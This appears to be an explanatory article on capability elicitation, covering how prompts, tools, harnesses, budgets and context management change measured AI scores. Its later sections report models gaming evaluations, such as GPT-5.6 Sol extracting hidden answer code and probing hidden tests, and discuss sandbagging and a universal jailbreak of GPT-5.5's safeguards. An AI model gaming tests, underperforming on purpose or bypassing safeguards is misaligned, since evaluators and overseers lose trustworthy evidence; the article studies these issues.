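# How restricted search spaces limit what capability elicitation establishes about AI systems

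## What capability elicitation is and why it tests only part of what is possible

Capability elicitation is the attempt to find out what a trained AI model can do by varying its instructions, the tools it can call, the software that runs it and the computing time it gets. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing organisations use it to judge whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or finish a long programming job. Nobody can try every set-up, so an elicitation study covers only a small part of what is possible. This limit matters much more when the model fails than when it succeeds.

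*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from tests of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question was about the film *Blow Out*, and the evidence for it was in the summary of an article on George Litto, the film's producer. The software around the model ran two searches and then asked for an answer. In the original version, the second search query only restated the question. None of the 128 runs retrieved the Litto text, and the model answered that its passages did not mention the producer. A revised version searched instead for the name found in the first round. With the same weights, the model then reached the text in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

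Extra resources probably do not explain the change, because in the study's main HotpotQA runs both the original and the revised software could make at most four calls to the model and two searches, with up to seven passages per search.

An evaluator who had only the original version would have seen 128 failures and no successes, which is strong evidence only about that version. A 129th run would almost certainly have failed too, because the text the answer depended on never reached the model.

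### Terms

The field has no standard terminology, and many authors write "scaffold" where others write "harness". The table defines the terms as later sections use them.

| Term | Meaning | In the *Blow Out* case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network, with its weights fixed | Qwen3-8B |
| Prompt | Text that the model receives as input | The instruction to write a follow-up query from the passages found so far |
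| Tool | A function outside the model that the system can call | Keyword search over Wikipedia passages |
| Harness | Everything around the model that lets it act: prompts, tools, control loop, memory, retries | The program that searches, summarises, searches again and asks for an answer |
| Budget | The tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes), attempts, time or money allowed for each task | Four model calls and two searches per run |
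| Configuration | One harness with its settings and its budget | The revised harness, under those caps, at a fixed level of randomness in the model's output |
| Attempt | One complete run at a task | One of the 128 runs |

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the agent harness, which lets a model act, from the evaluation harness, which supplies the tasks, records the runs and grades them. Here "harness" always means the agent harness, such as Anthropic's programming product Claude Code.

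Evaluators also have to choose what counts as the system being tested. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes two natural choices. If the evaluator is testing the bare model, a new prompt or tool result is just another input to the same system, while fine-tuning (more training, which changes the weights) produces a different one. If the evaluator is testing the deployed system, changing the prompt template, harness or tool is enough to make it a different system. Under the second choice, the 128 failures are valid evidence that the system tested could not answer that question. They are misleading only if read as a fact about Qwen3-8B itself. Most claims people care about are about the model, since anyone with access to it can write a new harness.

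Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores low because of its configuration and would do better under another admissible one. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual remedies. Evaluators can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and pick the best, run the model in a loop that refines its work, or have several copies criticise one another. Elicitation need not aim for the highest score anyone could reach. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines it as work after training that brings a model's measured abilities to the level relevant to the evaluation's objective. That level differs between a hospital that wants to know how a model will perform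 in its own software and a government worried about skilled attackers.

Models choose their words partly at random, so a configuration can fail a task and pass it on the next attempt. Evaluators handle this with pass@k, the expected share of tasks that a configuration solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose an evaluator runs each of *N* tasks *n* times, and task *i* succeeds $c_i$ times. The standard estimate, which Kim and colleagues use, starts from the chance $q_i$ that *k* runs of task *i*, drawn from the *n* on record, are all failures. It averages that chance over the tasks and subtracts the result from one:

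$$q_i=\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\frac{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_N}{N}$$ For the *Blow Out* question under the revised harness, $n=128$ and $c=122$, which gives a pass@1 of 95.3% and a pass@2 of 99.8%. Under the original harness $c=0$, and the estimate is zero for every *k* up to 128.

The choice of *k* changes what pass@k measures. Suppose one configuration always solves the first of two tasks and never the second, while another solves each of them half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with four attempts the first configuration stays at 50% and the second reaches about 94%. An attacker who needs one working exploit, and can check whether it works, cares about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. A company whose customers expect the right answer every time cares about the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^k. A system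 that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### The best score over a search space

Write $s(m,h)$ for the score of model $m$ under configuration $h$: the score one would expect on a given set of tasks, with a given method of grading. Let $H$ be the search space, the set of configurations that the evaluator could have tried under the evaluation's own rules. The best score that the space allows is

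$$\max_{h\in H} s(m,h)$$

Now let the rules admit more configurations, so that $H$ grows into a larger space $H'$. Whatever did best in $H$ is still available in $H'$, so the maximum can rise or stay where it was, and it cannot fall. The same reasoning applies one step down. An evaluator never runs all of $H$, only some tried set $T$ inside it. Hence

$$\max_{h\in T} s(m,h)\;\le\;\max_{h\in H} s(m,h)\;\le\;\max_{h\in H'} s(m,h)$$

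The best true score among the configurations tried is a lower bound on the best true score in the whole search space, and in any wider space. For the *Blow Out* question, the maximum is about 0 if only the original harness is tried. Adding the revised harness raises the maximum to about 0.95, and adding a third harness that never works leaves it unchanged.

Enlarging a search space cannot lower the best result it contains, but a search of the larger space may not find anything better, and a generous configuration may not beat a lean one. When Kim and colleagues raised the caps to twelve model calls, twelve searches and twenty passages, the harnesses that their optimising program found solved 87.2% of questions at least once in 128 attempts, against 87.8% under the tight caps. The true maximum had not dropped, because every lean harness was still allowed. The search just did not find harnesses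 that solved more questions, and the 0.6-point difference is well within the spread between runs.

The inequality also holds only for true scores, but an evaluator sees measured ones. If ten configurations each have a true score of 50% and each is tested on 20 tasks, the highest measured score will average about 67% through luck alone. Reporting that figure as a lower bound would be false. An evaluator can avoid this error by choosing the configuration on one set of tasks and scoring it on a separate set. The International Network counts failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

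In practice, elicitation tries only a small part of the possible configurations. Ten prompt templates, five sets of tools, four control loops, three ways of handling memory and five budgets already make 3,000 configurations, and running each on 300 tasks with 128 attempts per task would take about 115 million runs. The full set is larger still, because prompts and harness code are free text and no finite list can cover every possibility. Each optimisation run in the HotpotQA study proposed at most 40 harnesses.

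### What a success establishes and what a failure leaves open

An evaluator can show that a model can reach some score *t* on a class of tasks by finding one configuration that reaches it. Showing that the model cannot reach *t* requires either running every configuration in the space and seeing each fall short, or giving an argument that covers the ones nobody ran. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations can set lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. In October 2026, Mahran called the point a commonplace.

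Barnett and Thiergart's main example involved a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B. In a security benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory-overflow vulnerabilities. With a new harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The evidence and the model are both old, and Barnett and Thiergart thought that later models might rely less on elaborate harnesses, but the argument does not depend on the size of the improvement.

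A success has to be valid before it proves anything. On a four-option multiple-choice question, eight blind guesses will include the right answer 90% of the time, so a high pass@8 is weak evidence of capability. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists other ways a model can get credit without having the capability. It may exploit a shortcut in the task or the scorer ("reward hacking"), or the answer may have been in its training data or accessible through its browser. The playbook cites a case from METR, an independent evaluator that estimates the length of tasks a model can handle, measured in human working time. GPT-5.4's raw results gave an estimate of roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after human reviewers excluded the runs in which the model had gamed the scoring.

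Even a valid success shows only that some configuration works for tasks like those tested. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a 60% score on a standard question set predicts performance on more questions from that set much better than on messier work outside it.

A failure has more possible causes. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully), and notes that poor performance does not necessarily mean a lack of competence. Anthropic's engineers advise that when a frontier model scores zero across a hundred attempts, the most likely explanation is a broken task. In the *Blow Out* case, the task was sound and the model was capable of it, but one search query was at fault. A model may also refuse the task or underperform on purpose. Mahran argues that no amount of prompting exposes a model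 that hides its ability well enough, so a wider search fixes under-elicitation but may not reveal hidden ability.

A failure to elicit a capability is evidence about the configurations tried. Repeated attempts can put a statistical limit on the success rate under each of them, but that limit does not apply to a configuration that nobody ran. *Frontier Lag (2026)*, an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes that a published statement about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it doesn't include an account of the elicitation.

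### Who runs these evaluations and what rests on them

Developers can test their models before anyone outside has access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: sandboxed research, use by employees, and outside release. The company evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before moving to the next. It cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it has held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

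Governments and independent organisations run their own tests. UK AISI uses elicitation in its work on cyber risk, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, and its findings inform the British government's view of AI risk. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart published a joint assessment finding that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The International Network, which links institutes and governments from nine countries and the European Union, writes guidance for third-party evaluators. Among the independent organisations, METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and Apollo Research has tested whether a model deliberately underperforms when a high score might block its release.

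Outside evaluators can search only the systems and configurations they have access to. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give UK AISI access to their new models. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the American centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. An unpublished evaluation may still guide officials, but nobody else can check which configurations it covered.

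Capability elicitation informs decisions about whether to release a model, which safeguards to put around it, and whether it has crossed a risk threshold that a company or government set in advance. Many of these decisions rely on evaluators having searched for a capability and not found it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, often assume that a model that does not show a dangerous capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it.

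## Choosing the claim and the space that the claim requires

The safety cases that Barnett and Thiergart describe depend on a claim that a model cannot do something. A company choosing between two programming assistants wants to know which one performs better, and a company that already has one wants to know how well it performs on everyday work. An evaluator has to settle on one of these claims before choosing configurations, because a search that supports one may be nearly useless as evidence for another.

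OpenAI lists the harness needed for each of three kinds of claim: capability under strong elicitation, a controlled comparison between systems, and the robustness of safeguards against attack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also discusses typical performance in real use, and safety cases add claims that a system cannot do X. The table gives the four of these claims that are about capability, with *t* as the score that counts as doing X.

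| Claim | What has to be true | Search space it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model *m* can do X under strong elicitation | $s(m,h)\ge t$ for at least one $h$ in the space | Every set-up that a capable user could reasonably build |
| Model A beats model B under equal conditions | $s(A,h)>s(B,h)$ for a shared $h$ | One harness, or a short fixed list, with the same tasks, scoring and budget |
| Model *m* does X in typical use | The average of $s(m,h)$ over the configurations in use is at least *t* | A sample of those configurations, weighted by how often people use them |
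| Model *m* cannot do X within the reach of group *G* | $s(m,h)<t$ for every $h$ in the space | Everything that *G* could assemble with its skills, money and time |

When people disagree about whether a model can do a task, one valid success shows that it can, provided they mean the same users and the same threshold. If they mean different users, both sides can be right. For example, a model may find software flaws for a professional team with a custom harness but be useless to a beginner with a chat window.

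### What goes wrong with the wrong space

For a strong-elicitation claim, the usual mistake is to search too small a space. OpenAI asks for the strongest credible set-up, with the tools, harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. A plain harness built for comparisons can fall short of that standard. On OpenAI's simulated networks for testing cyber-attacks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context as a run gets longer. An evaluator who left compaction out could still rank GPT-5.5 against other models under that harness, but would understate what it can do.

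Comparisons between models are unreliable when the harness varies too. Suppose model A scores 60% with a plain harness and 70% with an elaborate one, while model B scores 50% and 80%. A wins by 10 points under the plain harness, and B wins by 10 under the elaborate one. If the evaluator gives A the elaborate harness and B the plain one, A wins by 20 points, but the result doesn't show how much of that gap comes from the models. OpenAI accepts either a shared harness or a set of standard harnesses that the evaluator fixes in advance. If each system gets its own optimised set-up, OpenAI wants the report to label the result as a system-to-system or strong-elicitation comparison.

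The International Network distinguishes comparable scoring from comparable test conditions. Scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model. The conditions under which models produce their answers, such as prompt format and reasoning effort, need to match only if the purpose of the evaluation requires it. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of should adapt the prompt to that model. The Network wrote this for automated tests of language models and mostly left agents to other guides, but the distinction works for agents too, because two agents can run in different harnesses and still be scored by the same grader.

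METR's time-horizon measurements, which OpenAI cites as a good use of a fixed set-up, allow the set-up to vary somewhat between models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses a small development set to choose each model's harness from a short list, which includes two general-purpose harnesses (ReAct and Triframe) and the commercial products Claude Code and Codex. It then runs the model on a larger, separate test set. Two METR estimates may therefore compare models under different harnesses. METR does take care when the test itself changes. After revising its tasks and moving to new testing software, METR (2026) re-estimated time horizons for 14 of the 33 models that had scores under the old version, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

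Claims about typical use require an average, but a search for the best configuration produces a maximum. If the model scores 40% in the set-ups of nine users in ten and 80% in the tenth user's, typical performance is 44%. Reporting 80% would mislead most customers. The Network recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, and it wants prompts, interaction style and task difficulty to resemble actual use. Testing through a bare model interface can also misrepresent typical performance, by understating it. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its programming agent, because users are likely to work through it.

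An inability claim needs the largest space of the four because it covers configurations that nobody has run. OpenAI's table has no row for inability claims. The closest row is on safeguards, where the evaluator has to mount the strongest credible attack that the relevant adversary could manage. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works across many prompts. They then used Codex to build a harness that preserved the pattern across turns and applied it to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. If they had only typed prompts by hand and found no jailbreak, the result would have supported a claim only about simple prompting.

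A search space can also be too large. OpenAI warns that too large a budget overstates how likely or severe a problem is for the attacker being considered. An inability claim therefore has to name the group it covers. Evaluators would need a state's budget to test "no user can do this", and few have one, but they can at least try to test "no amateur with $1,000 and a week can do this".

### Why the space needs an outer boundary

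If the answer to a mathematics problem is 4,817 and an evaluator adds "The answer is 4,817. Repeat it." to the prompt, every model that can copy text will score 100%.

If the search space includes that prompt, every model "can" solve the problem under strong elicitation, no claim that a model is unable to solve it is true, and any comparison of best scores ends in a tie. Of the claims in the table, only the one about typical use is largely unaffected, because hardly anyone writes such prompts and they carry almost no weight in the average. The evaluator therefore needs a rule that excludes the prompt. OpenAI's phrase about what a capable user would reasonably use suggests counting help only if it is available to the users the claim is about.

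The rule is easy to apply to the mathematics problem, because someone who needs the answer does not have it. It is harder to apply if the problem comes from a public benchmark and the answer is on a website, because a user with a browser then has access to it. The model would give that user the right answer, but its success is no evidence that it could solve a new problem. The rule therefore has to apply to the whole class of tasks in the claim, which means the help must be available for a new task of the same kind before anyone has published a solution.

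Hints come in degrees. Take a program with 200 functions, one of which contains a security flaw, and three hints that an evaluator might give:

- "Check every function for missing length checks." Any user could write this without knowing where the flaw is.
- "The flaw is in how the program handles memory." An experienced attacker might guess as much, and a beginner would not.
- "The flaw is in function 37." Only someone who has already found the flaw knows this.

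The memory hint is in the search space for experts but not for beginners, so a success that uses it can support only the claim about experts. A person who steers a run by hand also gives hints like this, often unintentionally.

A user who doesn't know that the flaw is in function 37 can sometimes make up for it with more attempts. An attacker can run the model 200 times, naming a different function each time. If the model finds the flaw 30% of the time when pointed at the right function, the sweep succeeds at least 30% of the time. For an attacker who can recognise a working exploit, the hint therefore reduces the number of attempts needed by at most a factor of 200. If the claim allows 200 attempts, the evaluator should run the sweep instead of giving the hint. A user who cannot check the results would be left with 200 candidate answers and no way to choose between them.

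The same arithmetic explains why the complete answer is usually inadmissible. Supplying a four-digit code saves an attacker at most 10,000 attempts, which they may be able to make if nothing locks them out, but a proof several pages long has far more candidates than anyone could try.

Tools raise a different problem. Suppose the tasks are timetabling puzzles and the evaluator gives the model a constraint solver, a program that searches for an arrangement satisfying a list of conditions. The rule allows a solver that is free to download, because users have it too, but not a private one that the evaluator wrote for these puzzles. A result obtained with the free solver supports a claim about the model with a solver, but doesn't show whether the model could do the puzzles alone.

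A second, much stronger AI model that anyone can pay to use would also pass the availability rule. A weak model that forwards each question to the strong one will score about as well as the strong one does, but it would be wrong to credit the weak model with the capability. Availability is therefore necessary but not sufficient for claims about a model. The evaluator also needs to know what users could achieve with the same help but without the model under test. To find out, the evaluator can run the solver from a simple script, or put a much weaker model in the same harness, and see how far the score drops. The Network describes human uplift studies in similar terms, as comparing what people can do with an AI system against a status quo such as internet search.

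### Intermediate steps from a stronger model

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference this kind of help can make to small language models. The models received partly solved versions of problems that they had failed. The paper calls this "scaffolding" in the teacher's sense of temporary support for a learner, not in the sense of a harness.

A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, acted as the teacher. It split each question into steps, solved each step, and wrote a series of versions with progressively more results filled in, but never the result of the final step. One example asks how much Janet earns a day from selling eggs. A model might fail the original question, fail again when given the number of eggs she uses, and succeed when also given the number left to sell. An and colleagues call the smallest number of filled-in steps that leads to a correct answer the minimum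 scaffolding level.

Without help, six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters solved 78% to 94% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They solved 18% to 46% in ToT Arithmetic, which is about dates and times, and 25% to 46% in Math-Hard. With help, scores rose on all three benchmarks. The rise was very large on a group of 65 ToT questions about finding free slots in overlapping schedules, where Qwen2.5-7B solved about 6% alone and another 89% with steps filled in.

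An and colleagues state that the gains do "not reflect improved model capability", though a careless evaluator could report that elicitation had raised Qwen2.5-7B from 6% to 95%. One of their checks supports this. When they replaced the filled-in results with uninformative placeholder text, accuracy fell from 100% to about 12% across three models. They present this as evidence that the effect is distinct from information leakage. It matters more for an elicitation claim that the models needed the actual values, which came from a larger model that had already done most of the task.

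This help only partly meets the availability rule. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B, so users could get its intermediate results. But a user who runs it doesn't need Qwen2.5-7B, because GPT-OSS-120B will also do the last step. The study also used the answer key, which no user has. An and colleagues kept a question only if the teacher reached the correct answer from every partly solved version, and they counted a question as solved if the small model got any version right. ToT questions have 4.6 steps on average, so a model had three or four extra chances at each question it had failed. These extra chances probably account for a small part of the gain.

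A prompt that tells Qwen2.5-7B to split the question into steps and solve them itself would satisfy the rule, since any user can write one.

Supplying steps still helps evaluators find out why a model fails. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B both score about 32% overall on ToT. On the 65 scheduling questions, Qwen2.5-3B failed 23% even when given every step but the last, while Granite-3.3-8B failed 8%. An evaluator could use that difference to decide which model to build a better harness for.

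### Which successes count

Limiting the allowed configurations does not stop a model from finding the answer itself in a place it should not have looked. METR (2026) reported several such cases in its June summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The source-code case is like the earlier example of a prompt that contained the answer, 4,817, except that here the model itself brought the answer into its context.

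METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. For its time-horizon estimates, it does six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 in total. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide whether to re-score them. After that, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long each task takes a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

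These rulings can more than halve an estimate, as they did for GPT-5.4. The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct harness. METR's standard method, which marks cheating as failure, gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and it warns on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update uses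 much longer and more open-ended tasks.

How to treat runs in which the model cheated depends on the claim. Marking them as failures suits a claim about how often the model completes tasks within the rules. For a claim about what the model could do, the resulting score may be too low, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Such an underestimate is dangerous when the claim is that the model lacks a capability. Discarding the runs makes sense only if the remaining ones are representative. For GPT-5.6 Sol they probably weren't, since METR was left with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting the exploits as successes would be reasonable if the claim were about breaking out of test environments.

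Re-scoring cannot show whether the model would have succeeded without cheating. METR believes the harness's prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so an evaluator making a strong-elicitation claim could rewrite the instructions and run the tasks again. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published summary, though METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

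Evaluators can also close loopholes before testing. In its January revision, METR changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. The International Network suggests isolating the test environment carefully and turning off internet access where the task does not need it. But if users have a browser, a model tested without one is configured differently from theirs, and its score may be too low for a claim about typical use or strong elicitation. Private or newly written tasks, which OpenAI recommends, largely avoid this problem because the model can keep its browser without being able to find a published answer.

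## How much prompts, tools, harnesses and budgets change the result

After fixing the search space, an evaluator still has to choose which settings to vary. The measured effect of changing a setting ranges from 0.3 points, when researchers nearly doubled an already generous token budget for coding tasks, to 80 points, when testers changed how a model kept track of a puzzle game. A setting matters when it keeps the model from something the task needs.

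### Prompts

A prompt can hide an ability by requiring the answer too soon. Language models write one token at a time, so a model that has to begin with the answer can't work through the problem in writing first. On a five-step calculation, much of the solving happens in that written work.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how changing the prompt affects results on HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmarking framework. HELM leaderboards typically test each model with one fixed prompt. The researchers used DSPy, a programming framework that builds and optimises prompts, to test five kinds of prompt on six models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, o3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. The seven benchmarks covered general reasoning (MMLU-Pro), graduate science (GPQA), school mathematics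 (GSM8K) and medicine (MedCalc-Bench, Medec, HeadQA and MedBullets).

HELM's prompt gave an average score of 60.5%. The same instruction in DSPy's format gave 61.4%, and a request to reason step by step raised the average to 66.2%. Two optimisers, which searched for good worked examples to put in the prompt, reached only 66.3%. They added about 1,800 tokens to each question, compared with 164 for the step-by-step prompt.

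The gain depended heavily on the model and the task. Qwen3 4B, the smallest model, improved by 12.6 points under its best method, while o3 Mini improved by only 2.3, probably because it is a reasoning model and works through problems without being told to. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 21.0% to 35.3% on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for a calculation from a patient's notes, but gained only one point on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions where it already scored 91.2%.

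The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks, though some of these reversals are within the margin of error. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 13 points under HELM's prompt and trailed it by 0.6 points when each model had its best prompt. The study is good evidence that the 13-point lead came from the prompt, but the 0.6-point gap is too small to show which model is better, because each score has a margin of error of about 3 points.

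All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and Aali and colleagues ran each combination once. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so asking them to reason probably helps less than it did here. Searching for a better prompt can also lower scores. One optimiser, which had only 35 training and 35 validation examples for MMLU-Pro, reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%.

### Tools and machines

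A missing tool blocks any step the model cannot carry out in text. A model without a command line cannot run a program to see whether it works, however well it writes code.

Once the model has a command line, more tools seem to add much less. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites figures from Morph, the company behind the code-search assistant WarpGrep, showing that WarpGrep added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes an agent for unsolved mathematics problems that can delegate work to copies of itself, keep notes and consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. On a related set of open conjectures, neither the more elaborate agent nor the library improved accuracy over a basic agent with minimal tools.

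A model that can run code can also write its own tools, which may be why supplying extra ones adds so little. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an example from a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. In a harness with a code sandbox, Astra wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting patrols. An evaluator who leaves out the sandbox also rules out all of these programs.

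The computer that runs the task can be a restriction too. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six limits on machine resources. When the limit matched each task's stated requirement, a brief spike in memory use could kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and the crash would be scored the same as a failure by the model. Success rates rose as Anthropic allowed more resources beyond the stated requirement, mainly because infrastructure errors became rarer.

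### Control loops and whole harnesses

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, identify six parts of a harness, including what the model observes and the checks on its work. Most comparisons change several of these parts at once, so they show how much the harness matters but rarely which part was responsible.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, came closer to isolating the effect of the control loop, which decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. Starace tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, and kept the tasks and conditions fixed. In one design, the model acted, read the result and chose its next step. In another, it wrote a plan and then executed it. A third divided planning, acting and rating among several agents. Changing the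 design moved Opus's accuracy by as much as 28 points. Starace registered the study in advance, which makes the result more credible, but 28 points is the largest of many gaps.

A loop can block a capability by fixing the model's next steps too early. In the *Blow Out* case, a plan written at the outset could not have included the producer's name, because the model didn't find it until its first search.

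Public submissions to SWE-bench Verified show a similarly wide spread. The benchmark has 500 real software issues from GitHub, and a system solves one by writing a patch that passes the project's tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 submissions without running any models. Nine harnesses used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 issues, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty submissions span only 8.8 points, even though they use different models. Among models that appeared with at least two harnesses, the median range was 15.6 points.

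The choice of harness explains only part of this range. Five pairings of harness and model were submitted more than once, on different dates, and their results differ by 13, 15, 27, 41 and 116 tasks. The largest difference is for a harness called epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose three submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Its developers had presumably kept changing it under the same name. That difference is more than three-quarters of the range across all nine harnesses.

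Liu and colleagues also tried to separate the harness's contribution from the model's with an additive equation:

$$y=\mu+\alpha_{\text{harness}}+\beta_{\text{model}}$$

Here $y$ is the score, $\mu$ is a common level, and each harness and each model adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The equation was fitted to 20 pairings of 10 harnesses and 7 models and accounted for 98.9% of the variance. The fitted harness effects spanned 37.6 points, and the model effects spanned 47.9.

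That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the equation uses 16 free parameters to fit 20 scores from 10 harnesses and 7 models. If harness effects were fixed amounts, the gap between two harnesses would be the same for every model, but a more direct check found that it differed in six of nine tests. For example, epam-ai-run beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The ranking of epam-ai-run and Agentless reversed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by subtracting a standard bonus for a good harness.

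Liu and colleagues stress that the submissions are observational data. Teams chose their own models and put in different amounts of work, and the submissions date from 2023 to 2025.

Controlled comparisons on newer models have often found much smaller differences. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) included Claude Code, which sent the most text to the model at each step of the harnesses tested, and mini-SWE-agent, which sent the least. Their average scores across four models on 447 tasks differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). In eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on the same model, scores differed by no more than 5 points. A specialised harness may not help much either. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares a general loop with a harness built for accounting. Of eight models, only Grok 4.5 had a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple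 comparisons. It improved by 7.5 points overall but got worse on 25% of the tasks.

The choice of harness can still change new models' scores substantially. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tests each of four models in four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2. Averaged over the models, the best harness led the runner-up by only 1.3 points, but for MiniMax M3 one harness beat another by 18.0 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, according to Morph's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the six leading models spanned only 4.9 points in the standardised harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* also cites independent monitoring of SWE-bench Verified that found differences of up to 11 to 15 points from the harness alone.

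The average difference between well-developed harnesses has probably narrowed, but some pairings of model and harness still work badly. A company choosing one harness for many models can rely on the average, but an evaluator looking for one model's best score should try several harnesses, because the best one varies by model.

### Context management

Between calls, a model keeps only what the harness or the provider's software preserves. On a long task, the record of past steps outgrows the available context, so some of it has to be removed. If the harness drops an observation that the model needs later, the model can fail a task it had already partly solved.

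The clearest measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle-game benchmark whose score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, and OpenAI's staff examined some of its attempts to find out why. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. It also deleted the oldest messages once the message history exceeded 175,000 characters.

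OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old messages. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the leaderboard underrates its model, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later measured a larger gap. It tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations.

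| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning setting moved the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness, but by only about 3 in the Provider Adapter. An evaluator who varied only reasoning effort in the Standard harness would have found that effort matters a great deal, without seeing that this was true only because the model kept losing its earlier reasoning. The best Provider Adapter run scored higher than the best Standard run and cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

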